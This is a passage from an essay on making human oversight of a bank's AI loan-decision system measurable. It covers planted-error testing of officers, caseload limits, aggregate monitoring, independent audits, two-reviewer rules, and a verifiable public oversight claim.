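Checking officers with planted errors takes little of their time. If the bank plants five errors a week for each officer, it will have about 250 results per officer after 50 weeks, enough to measure a 60% detection rate to within six percentage points. At six minutes per case, that takes 25 hours of each officer's time. If the bank only needs an average for ten officers, it will have 250 results after five weeks. Baggage screening is simpler in one respect, because a fictional gun disappears from the screen and the bag moves on, whereas a bank has to make sure that a planted refusal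 never reaches a customer.

### Equal effort and limits on cases

The Home Office's immigration tool asks officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may not override it if they think they lack a good explanation. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

A bank could ask for a reason in both cases, but at 30 seconds per reason, an officer with 60 cases a day would spend half an hour on explanations, and many would soon be stock phrases like "score looks correct". The bank could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of cases, regardless of the decision, which would take less time. It could also remove any preselected answer, so that the officer has to choose "approve" or "decline". To test such a change, the bank could give the new form to a random half of its officers and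 compare how many planted errors each group catches.

A bank could also limit the number of cases per officer. At six minutes per check, an officer with six hours for reviewing can handle 60 a day. Deciding what to do with any further cases is difficult. They could wait, go to another officer or go through unreviewed, and the bank should specify which in its policy. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also slow down the system's output.

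A daily limit costs money, because the bank would need nine officers to review 500 cases a day at this pace. It also doesn't guarantee careful work, because an officer can keep a file open for six minutes without reading it. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment offers some support for slowing people down, but it doesn't show what a daily limit would achieve. A bank can find its own limit by measuring how the detection rate changes as each officer's daily load rises from, say, 40 cases to 60 and 80.

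### Patterns that no single reviewer can see

Some faults are visible only in totals across many cases. Suppose a bank's AI normally refuses 20% of 2,000 weekly applications, and a change in the data raises this to 24%. An officer who reviews 60 cases a day would see about 14 refusals instead of 12, well within the normal daily variation. An analyst who looks at the whole week's decisions would see 480 refusals instead of 400, a rise more than four times the usual variation from chance.

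Gaube and colleagues illustrate how the two roles can work together in a hospital. A radiologist corrects individual reports, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the mistakes. A committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the supplier. The bank's equivalent would be an analyst who monitors refusals, overrides and missing data, and a manager with the authority to switch the system off.

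The analyst should also break down the figures by group and by officer. A system that refuses more women and fewer men could leave the total unchanged.

Monitoring can detect a change, but a system that has been unfair since its first day will look stable. A rise in refusals may also have an innocent cause, such as an economic downturn, so somebody has to check the files behind each alarm. Many companies already collect such figures, but there is no good test of how much harm monitoring prevents. It could help, though, since an analyst watching for unexpected zeros might have noticed the fault in the data of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool sooner.

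### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers can be careless, biased or under pressure, so they need checks too. The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from this point in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democracies limit officials' terms of office, require reasons for their decisions and let other institutions examine those decisions, rather than simply trusting officials to be competent and honest. Laux wants similar safeguards for the people who oversee AI.

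Green's institutional oversight would require agencies to have evidence before adopting a system. Laux's principles add to this by building distrust of individual reviewers into the process. He derives them from democratic theory and doesn't test whether they reduce errors. A bank could apply them by rotating officers between tasks and having a team outside the lending department reassess a random sample of files. That team shouldn't see the score or the officer's decision, because it may repeat them.

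A second reviewer sounds like an obvious safeguard, but the result depends on the rule for combining two opinions. Suppose two officers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. With 10,000 decisions and an AI error rate of 5%, the three possible rules would give:

| Rule | AI errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
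| One officer reviews | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Either of two officers can override | 80 | 376 | 456 |
| Both officers must agree to override | 320 | 4 | 324 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the bank should require both officers to agree before overriding the AI, even though they would then miss more of its mistakes. If a missed error does much more harm than one the officers add, the bank should let either officer override. Two colleagues with the same training will often make the same mistakes, so a second officer will change the results less than the table suggests.

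The people who check also need some independence. A team whose bonus depends on loan volume has little reason to find errors, and an outside auditor may hesitate to upset the bank that pays the fee. The bank can reduce this problem by letting the auditor choose the sample and by promising in advance to publish the result.

### Rewriting the bank's promise

With these measures, the bank could replace "a human makes the final decision", or the stronger "a human reviews every decision", with a claim that someone can check. Here is a version with made-up figures:

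> Our AI system processes about 10,000 loan applications each quarter, and three trained loan officers review the 2,000 with the least certain scores. They see the full application, payslips and payment history next to the score. They spend a median of six minutes on each case and review no more than 60 a day. They can change any decision without a manager's approval, and their pay doesn't depend on speed or on agreeing with the system. Over the past year, they caught 240 of 400 planted errors (60%) and wrongly changed 20 of 1,000 correct outputs (2%). We estimate that their review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 323 per 10,000. Our audit department, which is independent of lending, plants the errors and rechecks 500 of the other 8,000 decisions each quarter. If more than 20 of those 500 are wrong, or if officers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a quarter,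 we stop the system and officers decide every application. An outside auditor verifies these figures once a year. Any applicant we refuse can ask an officer to reconsider.

This version makes clear that nobody reviews most decisions. The 2,000 uncertain applications have a human in the loop, while the rest have only a human on the loop, who watches a sample and can stop the system. A customer or regulator can also disprove parts of the claim, for example by finding an officer who handled 90 cases in a day.

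The 95% confidence intervals for the officers' rates are about 55% to 65% for detection and 1.3% to 3.1% for false overrides. Even at the unfavourable end of both, review would remove about 140 more errors than it adds. The total of 323 is less certain, because it depends partly on an estimate for the 8,000 decisions that the officers don't see. The figures count all errors equally, so the bank should report wrongful refusals and bad loans separately if it makes a claim about harm.

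The stopping rule has to distinguish chance variation from a real fault. At the usual error rate, the quarterly sample of 500 would contain about nine wrong decisions, so more than 20 would be very unlikely by chance. If the error rate in this group rose to 6%, the sample would cross the threshold about 96% of the time. The bank must also be able to work without the system if it stops it. Three officers deciding 60 cases each a day could handle about 11,000 applications in a quarter of 63 working days, just enough to replace the system if cases take no longer without a score.

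Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors a system, who can intervene and when. When they applied it to a hiring process, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that could have led each to rely on the other. The bank should therefore keep an internal version of its claim that names who plants the errors, who reads the results and who stops the system.

Langer and colleagues expect companies to reach effective oversight only through repeated evaluation and redesign. The bank should therefore date the figures in the claim and measure them again whenever the provider updates the model, the officers' workload changes or a different group of customers starts to apply. Until it has done so, it should list the detection rate as "not yet measured".
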